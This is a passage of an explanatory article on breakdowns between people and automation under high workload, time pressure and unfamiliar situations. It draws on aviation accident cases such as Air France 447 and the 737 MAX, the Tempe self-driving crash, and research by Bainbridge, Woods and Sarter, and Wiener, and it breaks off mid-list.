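# Human-automation breakdowns under high workload, time pressure and unfamiliar situations

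## What counts as a breakdown in coordination between people and automation?

Human-automation interaction is the study of how people work alongside machines that do part of a task on their own. It is a branch of human factors, which combines psychology and engineering to study how people use equipment, and it developed largely around aircraft cockpits and the control rooms of chemical and nuclear plants. *Automation* (2003), a chapter of the US Federal Aviation Administration's design standard, defines automation as a device or system independently doing something that a person used to do. Examples include an autopilot that holds an altitude, a car that keeps its distance from the car ahead, and a pump that meters out a drug.

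Coordination between people and automation usually works. When it fails, people in the field often blame the circumstances, such as the operator being busy, rushed or facing something new. Woods and Sarter (1998), in *Learning from Automation Surprises and "Going Sour" Accidents*, draw on surveys of airline pilots, simulator sessions and incident reports to explain how these circumstances contribute to failure. When the process develops problems or speeds up, a person has to monitor and communicate more. A machine that takes effort to use adds to this work when the person is already busy. Earl Wiener, a cockpit researcher, used the term "clumsy automation" for equipment that saves work in quiet periods and adds work in busy ones.

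A coordination breakdown is a failure in which a person acts on a wrong understanding of what the automation is doing or will do, while the automation acts on settings and sensor readings that don't match what the person is doing or will do. Woods and Sarter offered the idea as an alternative to the explanations they kept hearing from accident reviewers, who blamed either human error or too much automation. When shown evidence of trouble, designers would reply that the system had "performed as designed". That can be true, and the crew may also have done what made sense given what they believed the automation was doing.

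### From operator to supervisor

A pilot flying by hand moves the controls and soon sees what the aircraft does. With the autopilot on, the pilot enters a heading, an altitude and a speed, then watches. *Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983) describes two jobs that remain for the person. The first is monitoring, which means checking that the automation works correctly. The second is takeover, which means taking control back from the automation when it does not.

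Both jobs depend on situation awareness, which means knowing the present state of the system and its surroundings, what that state means and what will happen next. Someone at the controls gains much of this awareness from the feedback each action brings. Someone who has only been watching may be slow to notice a problem or take over, which researchers call being out of the loop. Strauch (2017), in *Ironies of Automation: Still Unresolved After All These Years*, quotes Mica Endsley on the resulting conundrum: the more automation a system has, and the more reliable that automation is, the less likely the people overseeing it are to have critical information, or to be able to take over, when they need to.

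People who work together use talk and habit to keep track of what their teammates have noticed. Klein, Woods, Bradshaw and colleagues (2004), in *Ten Challenges for Making Automation a "Team Player" in Joint Human-Agent Activity*, describe a brigade commander in an army exercise who saw a critical event appear on a shared display. He called one of his staff about it because the display didn't show whether that person had noticed. Coordination takes this kind of effort even between people, and it takes more when a machine gives its user little information about what it is doing.

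*Coactive Design* (Johnson, Jonker and colleagues, 2014) presents a method for designing robots that work with people. It sets three requirements: each party must be able to see the other's state (observability), predict its next action (predictability) and correct its course (directability).

Visibility takes more than an indicator on the panel. Woods and Sarter measure observability by how much mental work it takes to understand the data. Airliners display which mode the autopilot is in, yet one pilot told them that changes can "always sneak in unless you stare at it". Designers also want machines that adapt to circumstances, but Klein and colleagues point out that the more a machine adapts, the harder it is for its user to predict. Christoffersen and Woods (2002) argue in *How to Make Automated Systems Team Players* that designers should build in both visibility and ways to correct the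 machine from the beginning. An off switch alone is a poor substitute, because a person who disagrees with the machine then has to take on the whole problem at once, often while it is getting worse.

### Five kinds of breakdown

The most obvious kind of breakdown is an automation failure that people miss. In February 2009, the crew of a Boeing 737-800 approaching Amsterdam set a speed of 144 knots, but the autothrottle, which adjusts thrust to hold a chosen speed, malfunctioned. As Strauch recounts, the speed fell to 107 knots, which was too slow to stay in the air. The pilots did not catch the problem in time, and nine people died.

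Investigators often attribute such cases to complacency, which means checking an automated system less often than its failure rate and the stakes warrant. Merritt, Ako-Brew and colleagues (2019) report in *Automation-Induced Complacency Potential* that researchers disagree about how to identify it. Some infer complacency only when someone has missed an error, which is close to circular. Others compare how often the person checked with how often they should have checked. This comparison is sounder but requires more data. A single missed reading, even a fatal one, is not enough, because someone who checks at a sensible rate will still sometimes miss a failure.

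People can also follow wrong advice from automation. None of the accidents that Strauch describes is a clear case, so this example is hypothetical. A flight director is a pair of bars on the pilot's display that show which way to steer. A faulty sensor makes the bars point up when the aircraft is already too slow, and the pilot follows them. Following wrong automated advice is one form of automation bias. The other is missing a problem because the automation did not report it. This second form overlaps with the missed failure, so some accidents will fit both categories.

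An automation surprise occurs when automation does something its user did not expect, or fails to do what the user expected. It can occur without any part failing. In July 2013 the pilots of a Boeing 777 approaching San Francisco reduced thrust by hand, and the autothrottle switched to a mode that did not control speed. According to Strauch, Boeing had not told its customers that this could happen, and only a small visual cue marked the change. The aircraft struck the edge of the runway about 20 knots below the speed the pilots had selected, and three people died. Woods and Sarter found that crews generally discover automation surprises from the aircraft's behaviour rather than from the displays. For example, the aircraft may fly past the point where it should have begun to descend, or through the altitude where it should have levelled off. By then the crew may have little time to recover.

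A failed handover from autopilot to crew nearly destroyed a Boeing 747-SP flying from Taipei to San Francisco. At 41,000 feet the aircraft lost power in one of its four engines, and the uneven thrust pushed the nose to one side. The autopilot countered with larger and larger inputs until it reached its limit, sounded an alert and disengaged. The aircraft went into a spiralling dive. According to Strauch, it was seconds from hitting the sea when the forces of the dive pulled the landing gear out, which slowed it enough for the pilots to understand their situation and recover. Klein and colleagues describe the same pattern when ice builds up on a wing. The automation compensates without the crew seeing it, so the crew has to take over late and unprepared.

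Coordination also breaks down when people switch off or ignore useful automation. Parasuraman and Riley (1997), in *Humans and Automation*, call this disuse and give false alarms as a common cause. Here, people have the wrong picture of what the machine would have done. Bainbridge cites a study by Ephrath and Young in which people controlled a single loop better by hand, but did better with an autopilot in the complex setting of a cockpit simulator. A pilot who distrusts the autopilot and hand-flies a busy approach gives up that help. Outside aviation, operators silenced an alarm before a 1987 passenger train crash that killed 16 people.

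Bainbridge also quotes a 1972 observation by Sinaiko that seems to conflict with the idea that people rely more on machines when they are busy. The men in Sinaiko's study let the computer do most of the assignment when loads were light, but overrode it much more often when loads were heavy. This does not by itself show whether they were wrong to override it.

### Busy, hurried, unfamiliar

Workload is the demand that tasks place on a person, relative to what that person can handle. A landing approach that takes all of a trainee's attention may leave an experienced captain with plenty to spare.

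Time pressure is a ratio:

time pressure = time the tasks require ÷ time available

If a crew has two minutes to complete a 90-second checklist, the ratio of time required to time available is 0.75. With only one minute, the ratio is 1.5, and the crew must drop, shorten or delay something.

Workload and time pressure often rise together, but either can be high without the other. An engineer tracing an obscure fault in a plant that is already safely shut down can have a very high workload and no deadline. A driver who needs one second to brake and has only one second is under high time pressure, since the ratio of time needed to time available is 1, but has only one easy task.

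A situation is unfamiliar if the person has not practised it, did not expect it, or cannot match it to anything they know, and it can meet one of these conditions without meeting the others. Engine failure at take-off is rare, but airline pilots rehearse it, and a crew that has just talked it through is about as ready as anyone can be. The 747 crew had trained for engine trouble but did not expect it late in a long cruise under autopilot. Investigators thought the captain could probably have avoided the dive by immediately disconnecting the autopilot and flying by hand, as all pilots train to do.

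Wholly new situations are harder still. Bainbridge distinguishes events that are new only to the trainee, which trainers can simulate, from faults that nobody has foreseen. Trainers cannot simulate those faults, so they can only give people practice in solving problems with the information they have.

Operators can make serious mistakes even when they have plenty of time. In 2010 an oil pipeline ruptured near Marshall, Michigan, and alarms went off almost immediately in the control centre in Edmonton, Canada. Strauch writes that for over 17 hours the controllers took the alarms for signs of a column separation, a break in the flow that can occur where a pipeline rises and falls. They ran the pumps twice to close the supposed gap, which drove more oil out through the rupture. More than 800,000 gallons spilled. The controllers had trained on simulators, but the training had become routine and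 did not prepare them to recognise this event.

Woods and Sarter list unusualness, tempo and criticality (how much is at stake) as separate factors that each increase the demands on a person. These factors tend to occur together in real emergencies, so it is hard to tell from an accident report which of them caused the breakdown. This is a good reason to run experiments that vary one factor at a time.

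### What "more automation" means

Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000), in *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation*, split what a machine can take over into four stages. In a cockpit they look like this:

1. Gathering information: sensors measure airspeed and altitude.
2. Analysing it: a display projects the flight path ahead and marks high ground.
3. Choosing an action: a collision-avoidance system displays an instruction to climb.
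4. Carrying it out: the autothrottle changes the thrust.

Each stage has its own scale, from fully manual to fully automatic, and the degree of automation is how much of a task the machine does across all the stages. A system can be more automated because it does more within a stage or because it reaches into later stages, so two systems can't always be ranked. The collision-avoidance system works out what to do and leaves the flying to the pilot, while the autothrottle moves the throttles but leaves the choice of speed to the pilot, so neither is clearly more automated. But a system that worked out the climb and also flew it would be more automated than one that only displayed it.

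Which stages are automated affects which breakdowns can happen. A person can act on a machine's wrong advice only if the machine analyses information or chooses an action and leaves the person to carry it out. A failed takeover can happen only if the machine was carrying out the action. It is less clear how well the four-stage model predicts behaviour. Jamieson and Skraaning, who study operators in process control, agree with fellow researcher David Kaber that such models may not describe what operators do in complex systems. They want research to move away from constrained, artificial situations. It is therefore safer to use the four stages to describe a machine than to predict what its users will do.

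### Bainbridge's argument

Bainbridge, a psychologist at University College London, was writing mainly about process plants, with examples from the flight deck. She argues that designers regard the operator as unreliable and inefficient, so they automate whatever they can. But designers make errors too, and those errors become operating problems. Designers also leave the operator every task they could not think how to automate. The operator ends up with an arbitrary collection of duties, and designers give little thought to supporting the operator in them.

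An experienced operator can change a process from one level to another smoothly with few actions, while a novice overshoots and the output swings around the target. Physical skills decay without use, so an expert who has spent years monitoring may now control the process like a novice. Strauch described a closely similar case on a cruise ship. The second mate saw the vessel making turns he could not explain, disengaged the automatic navigation system and steered by hand. His steering set off growing swings that heeled the ship to 24 degrees and injured 298 people. He did not know that the two senior officers had entered the wrong sea state and raised the steering limit before they left the bridge.

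Knowledge fades in a similar way, because people most easily recall what they use often, and they learn how a process behaves by acting on it and seeing what happens. Bainbridge suspected that the automated plants of her day relied on the skills of operators who had once run them by hand, and that the next generation would lack those skills.

Even an operator with intact skills needs a current picture of the process, which takes time to build. Operators of manual plants would come into the control room 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for the process. Someone who must take over from automation in a hurry doesn't have that time and has to act on minimal information. Takeovers also tend to happen when something is already wrong, so the operator needs more skill and a lighter workload than usual, and is unlikely to have either.

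The operator's remaining task is monitoring. Bainbridge cites laboratory work by Mackworth to argue that even a highly motivated person cannot keep effective visual attention for more than about half an hour on a source where very little happens. Alarms can alert the operator, but then someone must notice when the alarms fail. Making operators keep a log does not solve this, since people can write down numbers without taking them in. A deeper difficulty is that the company installed the computer because it makes these decisions better or faster than a person can, so the operator cannot check them in real time. Bainbridge calls this "an impossible task". Her last irony is that the most successful automated systems, which rarely need manual intervention, may need the greatest spending on training.

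Her argument only partly supports the common claim about busy moments. She concludes that people are impressive problem solvers without time pressure and less effective under it. But skill and vigilance fade in quiet periods, so on her account a breakdown can begin when nobody is busy. The paper is short and contains more argument than measurement. Its evidence on attitudes includes one plant she knew of where operators switched the process to manual on the night shift unless managers were present.

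Strauch, who investigated accidents for the US National Transportation Safety Board, judged in 2017 that Bainbridge's ironies remained unresolved and were unlikely to be resolved soon. His strongest evidence is that crews failed to monitor airspeed after handing control of it to the autothrottle at New York in 1984, at Amsterdam in 2009 and at San Francisco in 2013, even though the industry studies its accidents closely. The airline in the San Francisco crash had discouraged even occasional manual flying, which Bainbridge had recommended. Strauch also raises a problem that Bainbridge had not described. Designers keep adding functions faster than companies can train people to use them, so operators qualify on systems they do not fully understand.

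He also reports that accidents have become rarer. Around 1983 the United States commonly had two or three major air transport accidents a year. When he wrote, the San Francisco crash was still the country's most recent fatal accident involving a commercial jet. He credits more reliable equipment, better procedures, oversight and training, and systems that warn pilots of high ground and other aircraft. Cockpits became far more automated over those decades, so the decline is evidence against reading Bainbridge as saying that more automation must mean more accidents. It does not show that the weaknesses she described are gone, since better warnings may catch more of their effects. Strauch's accidents cannot settle whether those weaknesses remain, because he chose them to illustrate her points. Settling that would require knowing how often crews caught a failing autothrottle in time, which accident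 reports do not record.

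## Do accident and incident records show that breakdowns cluster in busy, hurried and unfamiliar moments?

Investigators can often reconstruct an accident second by second from flight recorders, video and computer logs. They can then judge whether the people involved were already busy, hurried or facing something new when the breakdown began, or became so because of it. A condition that appeared only afterwards cannot have started the breakdown, although it may explain why nobody stopped it.

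### Air France 447

On 1 June 2009 an Airbus A330 flying from Rio de Janeiro to Paris crashed into the Atlantic, killing all 228 people aboard. The *Final Report on the accident on 1st June 2009* (2012), by France's air accident investigation agency, the BEA, describes a mostly calm flight until the last few minutes. The captain had left the cockpit to rest, and two copilots were flying through a belt of tropical storms. About two minutes before the trouble began, they turned slightly left, probably to avoid weather they had seen on the radar.

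Ice crystals then probably blocked the airspeed probes. The autopilot disconnected, then the autothrust (Airbus's autothrottle). The flight controls switched to a mode in which the computers no longer prevent a stall. In a stall, the wings meet the air at too steep an angle to hold the aircraft up. The copilot at the controls raised the nose to 11 degrees within ten seconds. The aircraft climbed about 3,000 feet, lost speed, and in less than a minute was outside the range in which it could fly. It hit the sea 4 minutes and 23 seconds after the autopilot disconnected.

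The original fault, a wrong speed reading, lasted 29 seconds on the left-hand display and at most 61 seconds on the right-hand one. Neither copilot called for the procedure for this fault, which is to switch off the remaining automatic guidance and hold a known nose angle and engine power.

The first factor was unfamiliarity. Both men had practised with faulty airspeed readings in a simulator a few months earlier, but not at high altitude or with the string of failure messages that now appeared. Neither had trained to fly by hand at cruising altitude, where the controls need gentle handling.

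The copilots' workload was fairly low until the autopilot disconnected, then rose steeply, though the BEA thought that the turbulence and a wish to climb were already on their minds. In the 46 seconds before the main stall warning began, another alert sounded for 34 seconds, and one copilot read out messages that did not identify the airspeed fault. The stall warning then sounded continuously for 54 seconds, and neither copilot mentioned it.

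The captain was under the most time pressure. He returned about a minute and a half after the disconnection, when the aircraft was already falling fast. He needed the copilots to explain what had happened so that he could work out why it was falling, but they didn't have time.

The automation also gave misleading cues. The flight director bars vanished and came back several times, once set for a climb of 1,400 feet a minute. The BEA thought the copilot might have followed them. The stall warning was more misleading. When the measured speed fell below 60 knots, the computers rejected the readings that triggered the warning, so it stopped although the aircraft was still stalled. When the copilot later correctly pushed the nose down, the readings became valid again and the warning resumed.

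The BEA also criticised the industry's assumptions about pilots. Procedures for this kind of fault relied on the crew to steady the aircraft and then quickly identify the problem. This crew never steadied the aircraft, so they could not identify the problem.

### The 737 MAX

*Analyses of the Boeing 737MAX Accidents*, by Barshi, Degani and colleagues, concentrates on the first of the two crashes, Lion Air flight 610 in Indonesia in October 2018. The crew's workload rose early in the flight. As the aircraft raised its nose for take-off, the captain's control column began to shake, warning of an imminent stall. Seconds later, three messages showed that the left and right sides of the cockpit disagreed about altitude, airspeed and the pressure that gives the controls their feel. All four alerts came from one fault, a wrong reading from the left-hand sensor that measures the angle at which the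 wings meet the air.

The 737 dates from the 1960s, and each pilot has a separate set of instruments and computers. Boeing's design relied on the pilots to compare the two sets when they disagreed and decide which to trust. The Lion Air crew had to do this just above the ground with a continuous stall warning. When the captain called for the first steps of the airspeed checklist, which pilots are supposed to know by heart, the first officer did not respond. He then had trouble finding the printed version.

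The Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), the software that brought the aircraft down, had not yet acted. MCAS pushes the nose down by tilting the horizontal part of the tail. Boeing added it so that the MAX would handle like the previous 737. It works only when the flaps, which give the wing extra lift at low speed, are up. When the crew raised the flaps, as they would after any take-off, MCAS began to act on the false readings.

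If an autopilot fault drives the nose down, the pilot can stop it by pulling back on the control column. Boeing had disabled this cut-off whenever MCAS was active, so pulling back did not stop MCAS. The crew did not know about MCAS, so the aircraft was unpredictable to them.

MCAS activated 21 times while the captain was flying, and each time he used a thumb switch to bring the nose back up. He did not tell the first officer he was doing this. When he handed over the controls, the first officer did not use the switch enough, and the aircraft dived into the sea.

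Workload and unfamiliarity were both high from the start, but the role of time pressure is less clear. The pressure was acute at take-off, but the captain then kept the aircraft under control through 21 MCAS activations. The crew could have used the checklist to work out which airspeed reading to trust, and returning with the flaps down would have kept MCAS inactive. They had some time for these steps but seem to have had no attention to spare.

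The second crash, of Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 in March 2019, makes it harder to blame unfamiliarity alone. According to Barshi and colleagues, that crew supposedly knew about MCAS and had refreshed their training in how to disable it. If so, knowing about the problem and how to respond was not enough for the crew to manage the situation.

### USS Gettysburg

Shortly before midnight GMT on 21 December 2024, the US Navy cruiser USS Gettysburg fired on two F/A-18 fighters from the aircraft carrier it was escorting in the Red Sea. The ship's crew fired two missiles because they believed the jets were anti-ship cruise missiles, according to the Washington Examiner's *Avoidable mishaps during USS Harry S Truman deployment could have been 'catastrophic'* (2025). One jet was lost, though its crew ejected and survived, and the other narrowly escaped.

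The pressure in this case came from an ongoing attack by Yemen's Houthi forces, who had fired cruise missiles at the carrier group, according to The War Zone's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet*. The jet that the cruiser hit was carrying equipment for refuelling other aircraft. According to Air Force Times' *Five minutes of chaos* (2025), commanders saw what was about to happen too late to use "Bittersweet", the Navy's code word for possible friendly fire.

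The decision was hurried and the ship was under threat, but the causes the Navy lists began much earlier. In *Navy releases Harry S. Truman Carrier Strike Group investigations*, U.S. Fleet Forces Command (2025) cites too little joint training between the cruiser and the rest of the group, a lack of cohesion across the group, and a lack of "forceful backup" aboard the cruiser, meaning people who speak up to stop a mistake. Air Force Times also reports a long pattern of rushed training and failed equipment.

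The Navy does not list combat conditions or a high pace of operations among the causes of the shooting, though in the same release it says both contributed to the loss of another jet after an arresting wire failed in May 2025. Its summary also does not identify an automated system that misled anyone. The Gettysburg case is therefore good evidence that people misidentify targets under threat, but weaker evidence about coordination with automation.

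### A quiet drive in Tempe

The breakdown that led to a fatal crash in Tempe, Arizona, on 18 March 2018 began when the operator was not busy, hurried or in an unfamiliar situation. A Volvo that Uber was using to test its automated driving system struck and killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across the road. The US National Transportation Safety Board's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) reports that the road was dry and lit, and that the car was on its second loop of an established test route. The car had been driving itself for about 19 minutes with a human operator behind the wheel. Investigators ruled out fatigue, inexperience and poor knowledge of the system as factors.

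The system detected the woman 5.6 seconds before impact, when the car, at 45 miles an hour, was a little over 100 metres away. It never recognised her as a pedestrian or predicted her path. Uber had designed the system not to brake hard when a crash was imminent and to rely on the operator instead. Uber had also switched off the Volvo's own collision warning and emergency braking.

The operator was looking down towards her phone. She looked up about one second before impact and began to steer 0.02 seconds before it. The NTSB concluded that an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid the woman or at least hit her at a lower speed. It called the long distraction a typical effect of automation complacency.

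This was a coordination breakdown because the operator behaved as if the car could manage alone, while Uber had built it assuming she would be watching. She had very little time to react at the end only because she had not been looking.

It would stretch the term too far to call the situation unfamiliar just because she presumably did not expect a pedestrian away from a crosswalk at night. Almost every accident involves something the people in it did not expect, so if any surprise counted, unfamiliarity would turn up in nearly every accident report.

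A single case from a quiet period is enough to show that a breakdown can begin without high workload, time pressure or anything unfamiliar. Air France 447 is partial evidence for this. Its crew were cruising, and the BEA notes that little changes quickly in that phase and people concentrate less.

### How small problems "go sour"

Woods and Sarter describe a type of accident they call "going sour", first identified in studies of operating-theatre incidents. It starts with a seemingly minor event from which people could recover. But they misjudge it, leave things undone and misunderstand one another or the automation, until together they turn it into an emergency.

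Air France 447 is a clear example of a chain of mistaken responses turning a small event into a large one. The bad airspeed readings lasted about a minute, and the aircraft itself was still fit to fly. Lion Air 610 also began with a small event, a single bad sensor. The Tempe crash does not fit this pattern well, because it involved no such chain.

Woods and Sarter suggest recognising a going-sour accident by what its reviewers say. If they say that all the necessary data was available and ask why nobody put it together, the accident is probably of this type. The test is easy to apply but not very selective, because people who know how an accident ended could say the same about most accidents.

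Woods and Sarter explain that such accidents are rare partly because experienced people usually stop a problem before it becomes an accident. Pilots avoid features that have caught others out, and airlines restrict the use of some functions. Training managers told the researchers that the most important thing to learn was when to switch the automation off. Several other things also have to go wrong together, such as fatigue, poor teamwork, a late or rough handover, a run of small slips, or circumstances that differed from training.

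Woods and Sarter say three factors make automation surprises most likely: the machine acts without a recent instruction, the user has gaps in understanding how it works, and the machine gives weak feedback about what it is doing. High workload is on neither this list nor the previous one, and all three factors can be present on a quiet flight. In their account, workload matters mainly once trouble has started, so a breakdown may begin when workload is low and become dangerous when it rises.

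### Collections of cases

A handful of accidents cannot show a pattern, and investigators tend to write at length about the striking ones, so larger collections of records should give better evidence. The PARC/CAST Flight Deck Automation Working Group (2013), a joint group from the US government and the aviation industry, reported on how crews use automated systems to manage an aircraft's flight path. It made 29 findings and 18 recommendations. According to the business aviation association NBAA (2014), the group had 34 members and drew on accidents, incidents and normal operations around the world, as well as interviews with manufacturers, airlines and training organisations.

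A summary of the report, also titled *Operational Use of Flight Path Management Systems*, lists its underlying themes, including the complexity of systems and operations, concern that pilots are losing knowledge and skills, and how the parts of the aviation system depend on one another. These weaknesses are present on quiet flights as well as busy ones. They may do more harm when a crew is under strain, but they are not evidence that breakdowns cluster at those times.

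A smaller collection from the BEA bears more directly on unfamiliar situations. It compares reports and statements from crews in seventeen events that resembled the start of Air France 447. These crews also found the situation hard to analyse, and they rarely used the unreliable-airspeed procedure. Some could not choose a procedure with so many warnings going off. Others saw no need for one because they already knew the airspeeds were unreliable. Many noticed the stall warning and thought it made no sense.

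This comparison has an advantage over a set of accidents because the investigators chose events by the situation the crews faced, not by how badly things went. Difficulty was common, which supports the claim that unfamiliar situations lead people to misread their instruments. But these crews survived to describe what had happened, and some had attended to nose angle and engine power first. So a situation can often confuse crews but rarely end in disaster.

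The seventeen events can't show how much of the difficulty came from unfamiliarity, because there is no comparison with crews who met the same fault after practising it at altitude. The collection also leaves out any crew that dealt with the fault so easily that nobody filed a report.

### What the records can and cannot show

Accident and incident records describe the conditions in which failures happened. To tell from them whether failure is more likely in busy, hurried or unfamiliar moments, a researcher also needs to know how common those moments are when nothing goes wrong.

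An invented example shows how much this matters. Suppose an airline records 100 breakdowns in 100,000 flying hours, and 70 of them occur in the busiest 20% of those hours:

- busy hours: 70 breakdowns ÷ 20,000 hours = 3.5 per 1,000 hours
- other hours: 30 breakdowns ÷ 80,000 hours = 0.375 per 1,000 hours
- ratio: 3.5 ÷ 0.375 ≈ 9.3

Busy hours account for 70% of breakdowns but only 20% of flying hours, so breakdowns are 9.3 times as frequent in busy hours as in other hours. If crews were busy for 70% of their flying hours, the same record would show no clustering. The 70% should not be read as the chance that a busy crew will have a breakdown. Breakdowns occur at a rate of 3.5 per 1,000 busy hours, so more than 99% of busy hours pass without one.

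Woods and Sarter mention accident analyses that find human performance contributed to about 70 to 75% of aviation mishaps. This figure leaves out the occasions when a person prevented a mishap, but some readers misread it in a similar way and conclude that aviation would be safer with less human involvement.

Uneven reporting may also exaggerate the clustering. A pilot who selects the wrong mode in cruise and corrects it a minute later has little reason to report it. If the airline's crews report every breakdown in busy hours but only a third of those in quiet hours, the true number in quiet hours is 90, not 30. The quiet-hour rate is then 1.125 per 1,000 hours, and the ratio of the busy-hour rate to the quiet-hour rate falls from 9.3 to about 3.1.

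The general rule is:

true ratio = recorded ratio × (share of quiet-period breakdowns reported ÷ share of busy-period breakdowns reported)

For the difference to disappear, crews would have to report every breakdown in busy periods but only about one in nine in quiet periods. The records could also understate breakdowns in busy periods, because a crew with too much to do may never notice that the automation changed mode and so cannot report it.

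Accident records are also biased because they include a breakdown only if it ends badly. This makes them better evidence of when breakdowns are dangerous than of when they happen. A crew that loses track of the autothrottle at 35,000 feet usually has time to recover, but may have only seconds if it makes the same mistake just before landing. If breakdowns were equally frequent in every hour of flight but ten times as likely to cause an accident during an approach, accidents would cluster in approaches, which are busy, even though breakdowns did not. Woods and Sarter found that coordination problems showed up directly in their simulator studies and occasionally in airline service, mostly without serious consequences, and contributed to only a small number of accidents and near misses.

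The result also depends on whether breakdowns are counted per hour or per entry. Crews give the automation more instructions in busy hours, so they have more chances to get one wrong. If they made five times as many entries per hour when busy, the busy-to-quiet ratio would fall from 3.1 per hour to about 0.6 per entry, meaning each entry would be less likely to go wrong in a busy hour than in a quiet one. An airline deciding when to add a pilot would want the rate per hour, while a designer studying whether workload makes people misuse a control would want the rate per entry.

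### Hindsight

Even a perfect count of breakdowns would depend on judgments about which moments were busy, hurried or unfamiliar, and investigators usually make those judgments after they know the outcome. For example, nobody measured the workload of the Air France or Lion Air crews, so investigators inferred it from alarms, recorded speech and what the pilots failed to do.

The first two are reasonable evidence. An alert that is active for 34 seconds of a 46-second period would make any cockpit harder to work in. The failure itself is much weaker evidence of workload. Barshi and colleagues suggest that the first officer's silence and his trouble finding the checklist were likely symptoms of stress. They may well be right, but he might also have known the checklist poorly. Treating every missed step as a sign of overload would make overload appear in every case with a missed step, whatever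 the cause.

The BEA could not say why the copilot kept raising the nose, so it listed several possibilities. He might have been focused on the aircraft's roll, its speed or the messages. He might have been carrying out his earlier plan to climb, more or less consciously, or heading for clear sky above the cloud. He might have been too overloaded to make sense of the situation, or the turbulence might have hidden how the aircraft was responding. Only some of these explanations support the claim about workload, and the recordings did not show which was true.

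Knowing the outcome can also make a decision look worse than it did at the time. The Navy's investigators, who knew that the targets were friendly jets, found that the Gettysburg captain's decision to fire was "neither reasonable nor prudent", according to the military news site Task & Purpose. Their finding may be fair, since they also found that people at several levels could have prevented the firing. A fair test would measure how often crews under the same kind of attack made the same judgement about objects that really were missiles.

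Difficult moments that end well leave far fewer records. The BEA notes that thousands of flights each year pass without incident through the storm belt where Air France 447 was lost. The seventeen similar events in its investigation were ones that someone had written down. The PARC/CAST Flight Deck Automation Working Group was therefore right to include normal operations in its evidence. Unlike a collection of failures, data from ordinary flights can show how often crews are busy or surprised and still keep track of the automation.

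The same gap exists within a single flight. The Lion Air captain was under high workload, with a stall warning shaking his control column, and didn't know what was pushing the nose down. He still countered MCAS 21 times, but a table of accidents counts his flight as one failure.

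## Why does automation add work when people are already busiest?

A flight computer follows the plan the crew enters. When the plan changes, the crew has to enter the new one and check that the aircraft follows it. Plans tend to change at busy moments, such as when a controller assigns a different runway, a storm blocks the route or an engine fails. Much of the work of running the automation therefore comes when the crew is already busy, while much of the work it saves comes during the long quiet periods in between.

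Wiener called equipment with this pattern "clumsy automation." The term refers to when the work arrives, so a device can be clumsy even if it saves its users a great deal of work overall.

### What airline pilots told Wiener

In *Human factors of advanced technology (glass cockpit) transport aircraft*, Wiener (1989) reported a three-year study of Boeing 757 crews at two US airlines. The 757's flight computer could guide the aircraft from shortly after take-off through landing. Wiener asked the pilots to compare the 757 with aircraft they had flown before. They were enthusiastic about flying it but had mixed feelings about how automation affected their workload, errors and ability to manage the flight.

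In *Pilot Attitudes Toward Automation*, Hutchins, Holder and Hayward describe a questionnaire by Wiener, part of which they repeated in 1998. Pilots rated their agreement with 36 statements on a five-point scale. One statement was that automation does not reduce workload, because there is more to monitor. Wiener's pilots split almost evenly between agreeing and disagreeing with it.

Some of this disagreement may have arisen because automation made some tasks lighter and others heavier. According to Wiener's *Human Factors of the High Technology Cockpit*, pilots had less physical work but did more planning, monitoring and choosing between alternatives. They also spent less time looking out of the window in the terminal area, the airspace around an airport, where crews are usually busy. That fits the idea that the extra work comes on departure and arrival, but the evidence is indirect because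 where pilots look doesn't measure how much they have to do.

The US National Research Council (1997) similarly concluded in *Flight to the Future* that cockpit automation reduces workload in some phases of flight, but that the relief may be short and that monitoring and reprogramming can cancel it out.

The 1998 survey's results were slightly more favourable. Hutchins and colleagues received 562 usable replies from pilots of the 757 and the similar 767, who rated statements on a scale where 3 is neutral and 5 is strong agreement. These pilots leaned towards thinking that automation reduces workload, with an average response of 2.69 to the statement that it does not. But they also leaned slightly, at 3.17, towards agreeing that they spent more time setting up and managing the automation than they would have spent flying by hand. Wiener's pilots had leaned towards disagreeing. Hutchins and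 colleagues suggest that busier skies may have forced more reprogramming in flight, or that the two groups' airlines may have had different policies.

Pilots with more hours in automated aircraft were less likely to say that automation failed to reduce workload, perhaps because practice makes the equipment less clumsy to use. Pilots with more total flying hours were more likely to say it failed. Only about a fifth of the pilots who received the survey returned it, and they may not have been typical.

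### A late change of runway

Automation can lower average workload while raising the peak. Suppose a controller assigns a new runway late in an approach, and one pilot has 60 seconds to do four tasks in sequence, each taking 20 seconds. Reprogramming the flight computer for the new runway adds another 15 seconds, bringing the total to 95.

- without the computer: 4 × 20 = 80 seconds of work, and 80 ÷ 60 ≈ 1.33
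- with the computer: 80 + 15 = 95 seconds of work, and 95 ÷ 60 ≈ 1.58

Now suppose the computer saves the pilot five minutes of work in cruise. If the flight lasts two hours and the pilot's tasks would take 50 minutes without the computer, they now take 45 minutes and 15 seconds, or about 38% of the flight instead of about 42%. An airline that measured only this average would see an improvement, even though time pressure had risen in the worst minute of the flight.

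Without the computer, the pilot is 20 seconds short and can catch up by dropping one task, but with it the pilot is 35 seconds short. The pilot could then catch up by dropping two tasks, or by dropping one and skipping the reprogramming. But if the pilot skips the reprogramming and leaves the computer in control of the route, the aircraft will keep heading for the old runway. If the pilot forgets this, the result is a coordination breakdown. Switching the computer off avoids that problem but adds work, because the pilot must fly by hand.

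Pilots consider this added work when they decide how much to automate. In a study of nine captains and nine first officers, described in a Flight Safety Foundation article, some used the computer to steer between points on the route but kept more responsibility for altitude and speed. To hand those over too, pilots need time to enter the details, and more time to reprogram the computer if the weather or the controller's instructions change.

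The 15 seconds make things worse in the example because the computer takes no work away in that minute. If it could do one of the four tasks once reprogrammed, the pilot would have 75 seconds of work and a ratio of 1.25, which is lower than without the computer. In general:

change in time pressure = (work added − work removed) ÷ time available

Here we count only the work that automation adds or removes during the busy period. Five minutes saved in cruise don't count unless the crew can use them to prepare for the approach.

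### How one fault becomes many tasks

A runway change is a single, familiar event. Faults can create much higher peaks, and Woods and Patterson (2000), in *How Unexpected Events Produce An Escalation Of Cognitive And Coordinative Demands*, explain how. They drew on observations of people handling real and simulated faults in several fields. Their escalation principle is that the worse the trouble in a process, or the faster events move, the more information people must handle to cope. It works in four steps:

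1. The fault spreads. Parts of a process depend on one another, so one failure disturbs others and changes readings in many places. In a plant control room, this can set off an avalanche of alarms.
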